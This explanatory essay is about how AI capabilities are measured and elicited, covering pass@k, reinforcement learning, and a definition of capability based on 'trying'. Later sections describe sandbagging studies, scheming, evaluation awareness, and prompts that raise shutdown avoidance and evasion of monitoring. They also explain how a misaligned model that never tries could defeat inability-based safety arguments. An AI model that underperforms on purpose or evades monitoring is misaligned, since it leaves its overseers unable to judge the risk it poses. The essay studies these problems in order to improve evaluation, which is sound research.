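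Repeated attempts can also make a model seem able to answer a question when it is only guessing. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options is right about a quarter of the time, and will almost certainly be right at least once in 256 attempts. Gwern's remark that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge therefore holds only for answers that are hard to guess.

A 2 per cent success rate averaged over many problems is less informative than a 2 per cent success rate on a single problem. A model that solves two problems out of 100 every time and never solves the others will still have solved only two after 256 attempts at each. A model with a 2 per cent chance on every problem has the same average, but will probably have solved nearly all of them after that many attempts.

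### New abilities or more reliable ones

This arithmetic is central to a dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Yue and colleagues compared open models before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

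The trained models also solved hardly any problems that the originals couldn't solve in many attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that this kind of training makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce, and that it adds no fundamentally new reasoning. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

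Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, found a similar pattern with much larger numbers of attempts. These are their results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on two kinds of puzzle:

| Puzzle | Attempts per question | Solved before training | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 1 | 12% | 96% |
| Graph colouring | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 1 | 4% | 28% |
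| Counting legs | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the leg-counting puzzles, the trained model is more capable than the original model when each gets one attempt, but less capable when each gets 1,024. Over all the tests, a later version of the trained model solved 48 questions that the original never solved, but failed on 175 that the original had solved at least once.

One reply is that pass@k counts right answers even when the reasoning behind them is faulty. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted a success only if the answer was right and another AI model judged the reasoning correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model beat its original at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had tried to rule out lucky guesses by reading solutions themselves. They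 found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics questions that the original model rarely got right. This suggests that its success on school mathematics was not just lucky guessing, but they checked only a handful of the harder competition problems.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. In training, a model typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the model's chance of success on each attempt is probably around one in eight, so it would almost certainly solve the problem within 256 attempts. More training on that problem can hardly raise pass@256, but it does make the model's answers less varied, which can lower its chances on other problems. When Chen and colleagues trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts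 had failed, its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's.

The clearest apparent case of a new ability is in *RL Grokking Recipe* by Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), who devised puzzles in an invented programming language, based on a video game about sorting robots. A 4-billion-parameter model attempted each of 100 test puzzles 128 times and never succeeded. Those 12,800 failures suggest that its average chance of success per attempt was below about 0.02 per cent.

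Ordinary reinforcement learning didn't help, because no attempt succeeded, so there was nothing to reward. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for programs that passed some of the checks, and later switched to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 further training steps the model succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time. Then its success rate suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent.

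Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, suggest how making existing skills more reliable could create new ones. If a problem takes five independent steps and the model gets each right with probability 0.3, its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.3^5, or about 0.24 per cent. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the chance becomes 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. The model then sometimes solves a problem that it almost never solved before, without having learned any new step.

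Wang and colleagues trained models on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems and then gave them problems with two to five operations. They treated a problem as beyond a model if it failed 128 times in a row, which implies a success rate below about 2.3 per cent, and as feasible if the rate was at least 12.5 per cent. Training moved 22.6 per cent of the problems from the first group to the second, and the models then solved those about 60 per cent of the time on average. Some models also got worse at single operations they had done well before.

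A model with a 0.24 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 27 per cent chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts, and a 99 per cent chance in 2,048. Wang and colleagues call the gains from training new capabilities, but if we allow 2,048 attempts, the model already had the ability and training made it reliable. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes that the boundary of a model's abilities has moved if the model solves previously unsolved problems within the same large number of attempts. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many attempts to allow.

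Further training seems to affect different models differently. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a model got 29 school mathematics problems right only after training, but the original model had solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In contrast, *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features of a model's internal activity that were absent early in training and became associated with reasoning by the end. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) suggests that long training extends what a model can solve mainly on unfamiliar tasks, where the original model does badly.

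Zhang and colleagues' experiment can support either side. They let the untrained model write a solution, but wherever its first choice of word or word part differed from the trained model's, they used the trained model's choice. These replacements, at only about 4 per cent of positions, recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from training. The untrained model could evidently write most of the solution, but it couldn't make the decisive choices by itself, and simple rules for inserting words like "Wait" didn't reproduce the benefit.

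### When training starts to teach

The same uncertainty applies to eliciting abilities by fine-tuning. Evaluators would like a boundary, measured in data or computing power, between revealing an ability and teaching it. The Codex definition sets one by requiring that fine-tuning use much less data than pretraining did.

A model can perform two operations separately and still be unable to combine them. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught small models two operations on five-digit strings: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. The models performed each operation almost perfectly, but solved none of 150 problems that combined them, even with 64 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning then helped only one of the three models. That model had occasionally solved a combined problem in its training set, so there were correct solutions to reinforce.

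Qu also fine-tuned the models on a few combined problems before reinforcement learning. After 300 examples, one model solved 75.1 per cent of the test problems on a single attempt, up from none. By the Codex definition, the model was capable of these problems all along, because 300 examples are negligible next to pretraining, even though it had just failed 9,600 times and the examples showed it exactly what to do. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at combining steps to longer problems only if earlier training had included some two-part problems.

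The amount of data can also mislead in the other direction. One sentence is enough to teach a model a password it could not have known, while undoing a habit may take far more training even though the model learns no new facts. Fixing the model that couldn't stop writing required repeating its further pretraining without the mistake. This took much more data than 300 examples, but most of the improvement probably came from uncovering abilities the model already had.

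Computing power doesn't work as a boundary either. In Sun and colleagues' standard settings, each training step involves 768 attempts, so 450 steps involve about 346,000, far more than the 128 attempts per puzzle that the original model had. Training may have found a solution that the original model had a very small chance of producing, or the partial credit may have built up the solution piece by piece.

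The need for training also can't separate the abilities a model lacks from those it already has, because a model can learn from a prompt too. Balasubramanian and colleagues call an ability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. But a model that can't read a secret code may be able to read it once the prompt includes the key.

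Comparisons can reveal more than limiting the amount of training data can. Qu gave the same 100 examples combining two operations to a model that knew both and to one that knew only the first. The model that knew both then solved 6.4 per cent of the problems, and 45.2 per cent after reinforcement learning. The other solved none at either stage. Since the training was the same, the difference must come from what the models knew beforehand. To test for factual knowledge, an evaluator can fine-tune a model on some questions and test it on others whose answers aren't in the training examples. If the model improves on those, it probably knew the answers already.

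These comparisons require either a second model known to lack the ability or questions whose answers the model can't have learned from the training, and for many real skills neither is available. We can still usefully measure what a model can do after training with a fixed amount of data and computing power. "This model solves 75 per cent of the problems after 300 examples" is a definite claim, even if nobody can say how much of that the examples taught.

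### One model, many characters

A language model learns from the writing of a vast number of people and can continue a text in the manner of many of them. For example, it may continue a chess game with weak moves if the prompt begins like a beginner's game, and with strong moves if it begins like a grandmaster's. *Role play with large language models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) therefore describes such a model as playing characters. On one version of this view, the model's knowledge and skill are in its weights, which all the characters share, while aims belong to whichever character the prompt has called up.

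This would make capability and motivation independent by variation, since a new prompt could change the aims without changing the weights. It also implies that a character can know less than the weights contain, but not more. Similarly, an actor who speaks fluent French can play someone who speaks it badly, but can't improvise a fluent conversation in a language they don't speak.

Hoscilowicz provides some evidence that a prompt can drastically change a model's apparent aims. He gave models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, copying themselves or evading monitoring, and another AI model judged the responses. One 30-billion-parameter model showed such behaviour in 81.69 per cent of its responses when a short addition to the prompt encouraged completing the task without interruption. The figure was 2.82 per cent when the same model, with unchanged weights,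 was given an addition that required openness and obedience to human overrides.

A critic can answer that the model played one character throughout, an assistant that follows the prompt. The difference between the two prompts was also about 79 percentage points for this model, which had been trained to follow instructions, compared with about 35 for the base model of the same size. The base model might be expected to play a wider range of characters, but base models also follow instructions less reliably. Hoscilowicz warns against inferring intentions from these results, because incompatible accounts of what happens inside a model can fit the same outputs.

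Further training may also reduce the number of characters a model can play. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the original model began each set of 16 solutions in an average of 15.6 different ways, and the trained model in 3.2. If further training makes one character appear under almost every prompt, that character's aims are as much a product of the weights as its skills are.

Skill doesn't belong only to the weights either, if it means what we see a model do. Codex wrote worse programs after examples with bugs in them, and an untrained model solved more competition problems when its answer began with "Alright". One could keep the division between skill and aims by defining the weights' ability as the best score that any character can reach within a budget. This is the elicitation-relative definition, with characters as the elicitation methods. The division would then predict that a prompt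 can change a model's aims without changing this best score. Hoscilowicz's experiment doesn't test that prediction, because he measured the models' behaviour under the two prompts but not how well they could solve other problems under each.

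## A definition of model capability that includes trying

Defining a model's capability as its best score over a set of prompts and training methods leaves out what the model is trying to do. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) argue that under such definitions, models can count as having abilities they lack. They adapt the conditional analysis of human ability to language models. Roughly, a model can do X if it would reliably succeed at X if it tried. It is hard to say what "tried" means for a system that may have no intentions.

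The definition first separates the model from the conditions of the test. The model is just the function that turns a text into a score for every possible next piece of text. The prompt, the temperature, the sampling method and the software that splits text into pieces are background conditions, which an evaluator can change without changing the model. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as doing X. If X is adding two-digit numbers, each query is a pair of numbers, and the model succeeds if it gives their sum.

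### Three requirements

Harding and Sharadin want any definition of capability to meet three requirements. The first is reliability. They imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. One correct verdict is weak evidence that he can, because he may have been lucky. UNIFORM, an imaginary model that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random with equal probability, is an extreme case. If its vocabulary has 50,000 pieces and "57" is one of them, it will begin its answer to 23 + 34 correctly about once in 50,000 attempts, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that it can add.

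The second requirement is to distinguish competence from performance. A model can keep an ability even when a bad prompt lowers its score, just as Kevin keeps his skill when someone dims the lights. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from tests of whether a model understands that people can have false beliefs. A base model that can't answer in the required format may still show its understanding in the probabilities it assigns to each possible answer.

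A simple definition meets both requirements: a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably does X. Harding and Sharadin believe that most machine-learning researchers use something like this definition. They reject it because of their third requirement, that succeeding by coincidence should not count as being capable. For example, Kevin might judge every vase correctly because he has memorised these particular vases, or because he picks out the shabby ones and the forgeries happen to be shabby.

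Suppose a user tells a model to answer every question with 57, then asks for 23 + 34. The model outputs 57, which is correct, but it would have given the same answer to 10 + 10. Or suppose the user tells the model to answer every question with a random number between 50 and 60, and it happens to pick 57 for 23 + 34. Neither answer is evidence that the model can add.

Coincidences of this kind also affect real tests. In 2019, McCoy and colleagues studied BERT, an early language model that scored well at judging whether one sentence follows from another. The model relied largely on shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise, and it did worse on examples designed to make the shortcuts fail. Kıcıman and colleagues later found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a set of questions that researchers use to test causal reasoning.

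### The definition and its test

To exclude coincidences, Harding and Sharadin add a condition about what the output is for:

A model can do X if and only if, under some background conditions and reliably across queries for X, it succeeds at X whenever its output is best explained by its being directed at X.

They call the first half of the conditional "trying", mainly for convenience. An explanation of this kind is good if it correctly predicts what the model would have done in other circumstances, so an evaluator can test it by changing the input. The output is directed at X if it changes when, and only when, the input changes in a way that matters for X.

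If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", we can replace 23 with 24 and see whether the answer changes. We can also ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" and see whether the answer stays at 57. A model that is adding should pass both checks. A model told always to output 57 fails the first, because its answer stays the same when the numbers change. A model told to pick a random number will usually fail the second, because its answer changes even though only the wording is different.

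A model can also count as trying when its answer is wrong. A model that answers 56, changes this to 57 when 23 becomes 24, and gives the same answers when we reword the questions seems to be trying to add and getting it wrong. But it may instead be trying to give one less than the sum, and succeeding. Harding and Sharadin say that a model isn't trying to do X if some other activity explains its behaviour better. But any consistent mistake can be described as success at some other task. If an evaluator always prefers that description, only correct answers will count as attempts at addition, and every model will succeed whenever it tries. To avoid this, the evaluator needs evidence beyond the outputs that the model was aiming for the sum, such as training that rewarded following instructions.

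Inconsistent mistakes cause the opposite problem. Suppose the model answers 58 to "23 + 34" but 57 to "the sum of 23 and 34". Under the test, its first answer wasn't an attempt to add, because rewording the question changed it. Such changes are common. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, cite extensive evidence that models' answers depend on superficial phrasing, whereas standard theories of human testing treat mistakes as random. They propose asking each question in several phrasings and averaging the results. Harding and Sharadin's test would instead discard many of these answers, and more wrong ones than right ones if wrong answers are less stable. If a model gets 80 of 100 sums right, and the only answers that change with the wording are 15 of the 20 wrong ones, discarding those 15 raises its score from 80 to 94 per cent.

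Harding and Sharadin offer the test as one way to apply their definition, and describe some of the test's limits. It can't distinguish between two activities that always produce the same outputs. Understanding a language and merely tracking which words occur together might be two such activities. For some tasks, such as translation, it may be impossible to find a change to the input that doesn't matter to them. Evaluators may then have to look inside the model and face the problem of deciding what its internal states represent.

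### Discarding the outputs that weren't attempts

The definition leads to a protocol with five steps:

1. Decide what counts as doing X, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
3. Run the model on every query.
4. Use a test chosen in advance to decide which outputs were directed at X, and discard the rest.
5. Conclude that the model can do X if, under at least one set of conditions, it reliably succeeds on the queries that remain. Otherwise, conclude that it can't.

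Suppose a model gets 1,000 queries, tries on 400 of them and succeeds on 380. An ordinary benchmark would give it 38 per cent. The protocol discards the 600 outputs that weren't attempts and gives it 380 out of 400, or 95 per cent. If we want to know how well the model would do if it always tried, either score could be badly wrong. Writing s for the share of the other 600 queries it would have solved by trying:

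success rate if it always tried = 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × s = 0.38 + 0.6s

If the model would have solved only 120 of the 600 queries it skipped, s is 0.2 and the success rate is 50 per cent. Since s can be anything from 0 to 1, the data are consistent with any rate from 38 to 98 per cent. The protocol's figure of 95 per cent is right only if the model would have done as well on the queries it skipped as on those it tried.

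That is reasonable if the model skips queries for reasons unrelated to their difficulty. For example, a harmless word in some queries may trigger a refusal. It is unreasonable if the model skips queries because they are hard. A model could also skip the queries it would answer best, if its training made it refuse whenever it recognised dangerous expertise. The protocol would then underestimate the model's capability.

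Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model tries to answer only a very narrow range of queries, and suggest that evaluators then examine its internal states. But 400 queries out of 1,000 may not look like a narrow range, and evaluators can't tell from that share why the model skipped the others.

Step 5 can also favour the worse evidence. Suppose a second prompt gets the same model to attempt all 1,000 queries, and it succeeds on 500. We now know much more about its ability, but step 5 requires reliable success under only one set of conditions, so the 95 per cent score under the first prompt still satisfies it. An evaluator could ignore any conditions under which the model attempts less than, say, 90 per cent of queries, or report the share of attempts next to each score so that readers can compare 95 per cent of 400 with 50 per cent of 1,000.

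The condition about trying is more helpful when evaluators compare models. A prompt that suits one model may handicap another, so Harding and Sharadin would test each model under the conditions that suit it best, including specially worded prompts. The condition rules out prompts that contain the answers, because a model that copies an answer doesn't count as trying to work it out.

### Prompts and training on human ratings

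If a model never succeeds without trying, its ordinary score is a product of two factors:

score = share of queries tried × success rate when trying

Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain why different methods change a model's score. They think worked examples in a prompt get the model to attempt the right task rather than a different one. This fits GPT-3's improvement at supplying the last word of a passage once it had seen examples. They think an instruction to reason step by step makes the model more likely to succeed when it tries, without affecting whether it tries.

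The division is probably too neat. Worked examples can teach as well as clarify, and a model that has been guessing may start working on a problem only when someone asks it to reason. The reasoning prompt would then increase both factors.

Harding and Sharadin's explanation of training on human ratings is more important for safety. Suppose that before this training, a model tries to write a fraudulent email in response to 90 per cent of requests and succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts, so its score is 72 per cent. If training reduces the share of attempts to 5 per cent and changes nothing else, the score falls to 4 per cent, but the model still succeeds in 80 per cent of its attempts. Harding and Sharadin therefore say that the model has kept its ability and become much less likely to use it. They also recommend measuring and reporting how often a model tries, since this affects what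 it will do in practice.

They give several reasons to think that this kind of training leaves most abilities intact. It changes the weights far less than earlier training does, and the usual methods penalise large departures from the original model's outputs. Its effect can also be undone by a little further fine-tuning or by a well-chosen prompt. These last two reasons are the strongest, because it would be hard to explain how a short prompt could restore a skill that the training had erased.

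There may be exceptions. The systems in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that became more persuasive after such training may have gained a new skill or begun to use one they already had. Harding and Sharadin's definition would let us tell which happened if we knew which of the systems' outputs before the training were attempts to persuade.

### A model that never tries

Harding and Sharadin acknowledge a hard case. Suppose training on human ratings worked so well that a model never tried to produce hate speech, whatever prompt it received. We would probably say that the training had removed the ability. But it might still be true that the model would produce hate speech if it tried, just as Larry, who has a horror of red sweets, would take one if he tried. Harding and Sharadin aren't sure that the claim about the model is definitely true or false, because they use "trying" in such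 a minimal sense.

The protocol can't settle the matter, since step 4 would discard every output. If we counted a model that makes no attempts as one that succeeds whenever it tries, then UNIFORM, which never tries to do anything, would be able to do everything. Treating the absence of attempts as proof of inability would ignore the difference between a model that can't do a task and one that won't.

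One possible fix is to require, as Mandelkern and colleagues do, that some action leading to the result be practically available. Harding and Sharadin suggest measuring an action's availability to a text-only model by the total probability the model gives to outputs that would count as performing it. By this measure, writing hate speech isn't available to the thoroughly trained model if it gives almost no probability to hate speech outputs.

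A model that never sets out to write hate speech might still translate whatever it is given, including a hateful text supplied by a user. Translating is an action available to this model and would produce hate speech, so the model has the ability to produce it under the repaired definition. This seems the right result for anyone worried about what users could get from the model.

However, the repaired definition makes a model's capability depend on how it tends to behave, because it includes the probability that the model will perform an action. Suppose training reduces the probability of an attempt from 30 per cent to one in a billion but doesn't change the model's grasp of language or of its targets. The model may still have the ability under the original definition, but under the repaired one it loses the ability only because it has become so unlikely to use it.

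The repaired definition also conflicts with Harding and Sharadin's view that successful fine-tuning, if it takes very little computing power, is indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. If a small amount of fine-tuning made the thoroughly trained model produce hate speech, that would suggest the model had the ability all along, but the availability condition would imply that it hadn't. Each answer is useful to someone, because a company that lets people use a model only through its website needs to know what prompts can bring out, while a company that publishes the weights also needs to know what fine-tuning can restore.

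Suppose a content filter, separate from the model, blocks every harmful output before users see it. Harding and Sharadin say that the model keeps its general ability, and that only the combination of model and filter lacks it. If training has the same effect from inside the model, their repair implies that the model itself lacks the ability, even though users would notice no difference. The two conclusions differ because the filter is outside the model and the effects of training are inside it, but Harding and Sharadin also say that the model's boundary is largely a matter of convention.

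### Whether this kind of trying is motivation

Harding and Sharadin use "trying" in a much weaker sense than the ordinary one. By their test, a pocket calculator tries to add, although nobody would say that it wants to. It passes because its answer changes when we enter different numbers but not when we press the keys harder.

This weakness makes the definition suitable for systems that aren't agents. Harding and Sharadin call language models non-agents for convenience but take no position on whether they are agents. They borrow from Kittle several examples of abilities that don't require an agent, such as the human visual system's ability to identify colours in changing light. We can easily say what the visual system's output is directed at, but this is harder for another of the examples, an asteroid that can cause a mass extinction, because nothing about the asteroid is directed at extinction.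 Their definition therefore fits systems that turn inputs into outputs better than it fits other things we say "can" do something.

The word "trying" may still mislead. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on AI scheming for using words that imply beliefs, preferences and goals when the findings don't support them. Harding and Sharadin mostly avoid this problem by defining "trying" and explaining how to test for it. But a reader who sees only the conclusion that a model "didn't try" could easily think the model was reluctant, though the test provides no evidence of that.

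Even so, this definition brings back part of what motivation is supposed to explain, namely what an output is directed at. An evaluator who follows the protocol must identify this before computing a score, so the definition doesn't make capability independent of motivation. But the evaluator doesn't need to know why the output has that direction. One model may add two numbers because the user asked it to, and another because it adds any two numbers it sees, and both count as trying.

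It also does not measure how hard a model tries. A weightlifter who makes a half-hearted attempt is still trying to lift the weight, and a reasoning model that stops after ten words may pass the same test as one that works through ten pages. If the evaluator controls the amount of reasoning, it is another background condition, and the evaluator can look for the best setting. But if the model decides how long to reason, a low success rate may reflect little ability or little effort, even if every output was an attempt.

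Jo and Wilson offer a way to represent this difference. A language model's response time, unlike a student's, depends largely on hardware and network delays, so they suggest measuring how much computation the model uses on each question instead. Their formula includes a "deliberation propensity", which describes how freely a model uses computation across tasks. This propensity doesn't measure what the computation is for, since a model could also use a lot of it to find a convincing wrong answer.

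### How later papers define capability

Later papers have adopted Harding and Sharadin's way of describing tests more readily than their condition about trying. Carro and colleagues cite them for the need to specify the model being tested and the background conditions, and for the idea that a prompt is a template that turns a query into an input. But they describe capability evaluations simply as being about what AI systems can and cannot do. Hoscilowicz defines capability relative to a stated protocol, so he doesn't need to decide which outputs were attempts. An evaluator who follows him can report a refusal rate and a score, but can't infer from them what the model would have done if it hadn't refused.

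Jo and Wilson agree that evaluators should define capability before they interpret a score. They describe five theories from human testing, including a simple average of scores, a single underlying ability, and a set of separate skills. None includes a check on whether each answer was an attempt at the task, although some allow for inattention or differences in speed. When Jo and Wilson applied four of the theories to seven open models, one model had the same accuracy on two tasks but a lower estimated ability on the one with easier questions.

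Romero-Alvarado and colleagues keep motivation-like tendencies out of the definition of capability and estimate them separately. They found that combining the two kinds of estimate predicted success better than using either alone. With this approach, researchers don't have to decide whether each output was an attempt. But it works only for tendencies they have thought to measure, and a model could fail because of one they haven't.

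*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) defines a capability by its relations to tasks and to other capabilities. Reasoning, for instance, should be used in completing sequences and solving logic puzzles, correlate with good working memory, and be largely unrelated to emotional intelligence. If models' scores fit this pattern, we have some justification for saying the tests measure reasoning, without finding a reasoning ability inside the model or saying what the model is trying to do.

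The pattern could still depend on trying. Suppose some models often refuse any question that looks like an exam, and others never do. The first group will score lower on tests of both reasoning and working memory, so the two scores will correlate even if the abilities are unrelated. Freiesleben's method might expose this if refusals also lowered scores on emotional intelligence, which aren't supposed to correlate with reasoning scores. But if the models refused only the reasoning and memory questions, their scores would fit the expected pattern, and an evaluator could wrongly conclude that the models that refused lacked both abilities.

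## What a low score shows when a model may not be trying

If a model solves a hard problem, and not by luck, then it is able to solve it, whatever its reasons for doing so. But we can conclude from a failure that the model lacks the ability only if we assume that it was trying and that nothing else got in its way.

### How much a failure should count

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can carry out some dangerous task. A capable model that tries will pass the test 95 per cent of the time, and an incapable one will always fail. Let t be the probability that the model tries, if it is capable. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

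P(capable | failure) = 0.2 × (1 − 0.95t) / (0.2 × (1 − 0.95t) + 0.8)

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a model is capable of a task. If a capable model is sure to try, one failure lowers that probability to about 1 per cent. If it tries half the time, one failure lowers the probability only to about 12 per cent. If it never tries, the probability stays at 20 per cent, because capable and incapable models then fail equally often. But a pass proves that the model is capable, however rarely it tries.

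The formula doesn't include the chance that an incapable model tries, since it would fail whether or not it tried. The evaluator therefore needs to know how a model with the dangerous skill would behave, and experience with weaker models that always did their best may be a poor guide.

Repeating the test helps only in some cases. If a capable model tries half the time, independently on each occasion, five failures in a row lower the probability that the model is capable to about 1 per cent. But if a capable model is equally likely to be one that always tries or one that never does, no number of failures can lower that probability below 11 per cent. The evaluator would learn more from an elicitation method that made an attempt more likely. If t, the chance that a capable model tries, is 0.9, a single failure lowers the probability that the model is capable to 3.5 per cent.

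### Deliberate underperformance

An evaluator can usually see that a model has refused. It is harder to identify what AI researchers call sandbagging, in which a model gives wrong answers because a low score serves some aim, since the model looks like one that can't answer correctly.

*Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which leading models underperformed selectively when instructed to. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models trained to underperform imitated weaker models well enough to defeat detection methods based on accuracy.

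There is less evidence about models that underperform without being told to. Cacioli cites a 2024 finding that some leading models did so as part of a wider pattern of scheming. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that cues about the consequences of a test can make a model underperform, even if nobody has trained it to deceive. Researchers designed these experiments to elicit the behaviour, so the results don't show how common it is in ordinary testing.

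*Propensities Please* (2026) points out that underperformance is hard to detect because it is relative to the model's capability, which may be unknown. An evaluator needs to know what the model can do to recognise a score as too low, but that is what the test was supposed to measure.

### Looking for scores below chance

Psychologists partly get around this problem by looking for scores far below chance when they suspect someone of faking memory loss. Cacioli tried this method on three small open models: Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3-8B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini.

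Each model answered 500 ten-option questions in each of four subjects (physics, law, psychology and economics) under four kinds of instruction, for a total of 24,000 answers across all models. Guessing would get 10 per cent right. The first kind of instruction asked for normal answers, and the second told the model to underperform deliberately. The third included an instruction to pick the option least likely to be correct. The fourth warned that the test was important but didn't ask for a low score.

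Cacioli decided in advance that the method would need at least three of the 12 combinations of model and subject to fall significantly below 10 per cent when the models were underperforming on instruction. None did. The lowest score was 15.6 per cent, for Llama in law. The results for economics show how differently the models responded:

| Model | Normal answers | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely option |
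|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% |
| Llama | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Phi | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% |

Qwen and Phi largely did not follow the instruction to underperform. They gave the same answer as before on 61 to 89 per cent of questions, depending on the subject. Yet both could avoid right answers very reliably when instructed to pick the least likely option.

When told to do badly, Llama shifted towards the two middle options, E and F, rather than avoiding right answers. It chose one of them 58 per cent of the time. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy was 32.7 percentage points higher with the instruction to do badly than without it.

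Cacioli's explanation is that the instruction to "deliberately underperform" doesn't specify a method. A model can lower its score by answering more randomly or by favouring one position, without working out which answer is right. To pick the least likely option, it would have to compare the options. Language models often favour certain positions already, and the instruction can strengthen this bias. Phi chose the last option, J, 18.8 per cent of the time normally and 28.9 per cent of the time when told to underperform.

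The options were always in the same order, so Llama might have been choosing particular wrong answers that happened to be at E and F. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this by rotating the options, which moved every answer to a new letter. Llama chose E 51.2 per cent of the time before the rotation and 49.9 per cent after it. With the rotated options, it got 72.1 per cent of questions right when the correct answer was at E, and 4.3 per cent when it was at A. Its normal accuracy was 38.0 per cent.

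However, Llama wasn't simply repeating a letter, since it gave the same one before and after the rotation on only 37.3 per cent of questions. Cacioli had set 50 per cent in advance as the threshold for a fixed positional rule. When the answer was at E, Llama was right 72.1 per cent of the time. A model that ignored the content but chose E as often as Llama did would have been right only about half the time. Llama seems to have still favoured right answers while underperforming, whereas the below-chance method detects a model that avoids them.

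Even a score below chance would reveal less on these ten-option questions than on a memory test with pairs of drawings. A person who reliably avoids the right answer must know which it is when there are only two options, but when there are ten, they need only recognise one wrong answer. A model that could rule out one absurd option in each question, and knew nothing else, could score zero by always choosing that option. If it tried its best, it would get only one in nine right.

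Cacioli suggests that evaluators look for answers unusually concentrated in a few positions. This check would have exposed Llama, but Llama was the only one of the three models that complied. Nobody knows how often other kinds of pressure produce the same pattern in a model that is trying. A more sophisticated model that chose its wrong answers by their content wouldn't produce the pattern.

### Rules that depend on what a model can do

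Regulators and developers base duties on a model's capabilities, so a model's failing a test can determine which precautions its developer has to take. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to define tiers of risk in terms of capabilities. Developers may also include propensities.

The code's rules on elicitation treat a model's unwillingness mainly as a source of error to remove before measuring capability. They also require elicitation to match what people who might misuse the model could realistically manage. For misuse, this gives a practical way to decide how large the evaluator's budget should be. It is less helpful for a model that might cause harm on its own initiative, because there is then no outside attacker to match.

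AI companies also publish safety frameworks, policies that link precautions to the dangers of their models. Anthropic's framework sets thresholds for automating AI research and for helping to develop new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues separately about what the company's models can do and what they are disposed to do. Its first claim about misalignment is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and later claims concern how likely they are to be misaligned. The limitations it lists include that models might have stronger covert capabilities and might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

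### Low risk because the model cannot

Anthropic's Risk Report concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that conclusion for the evaluation organisation METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed with it as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

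When an argument of this kind relies on tests to show that a model is unable to do something, it assumes that the model was trying to do well on them, even though the argument seems to make no claim about the model's motivations.

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of being capable of serious harm and, independently, a 10 per cent chance of being misaligned. It then fails a test that a capable model passes 95 per cent of the time if it tries. If every model tries, the chance that the model is both capable and misaligned falls to about 0.12 per cent. If misaligned models never try, the chance is about 2.4 per cent, or about 20 times as high. In that case, the failure rules out most of the possibilities in which the model is capable and aligned, but none in which it is capable and misaligned.

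The argument is therefore stronger when some of the evidence comes from outside formal tests. In an earlier review, METR (2026) considered the claim in Anthropic's February 2026 report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR found the report's evidence inadequate, partly because it relied on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. But METR agreed with the conclusion because its own evaluations indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so in any of them.

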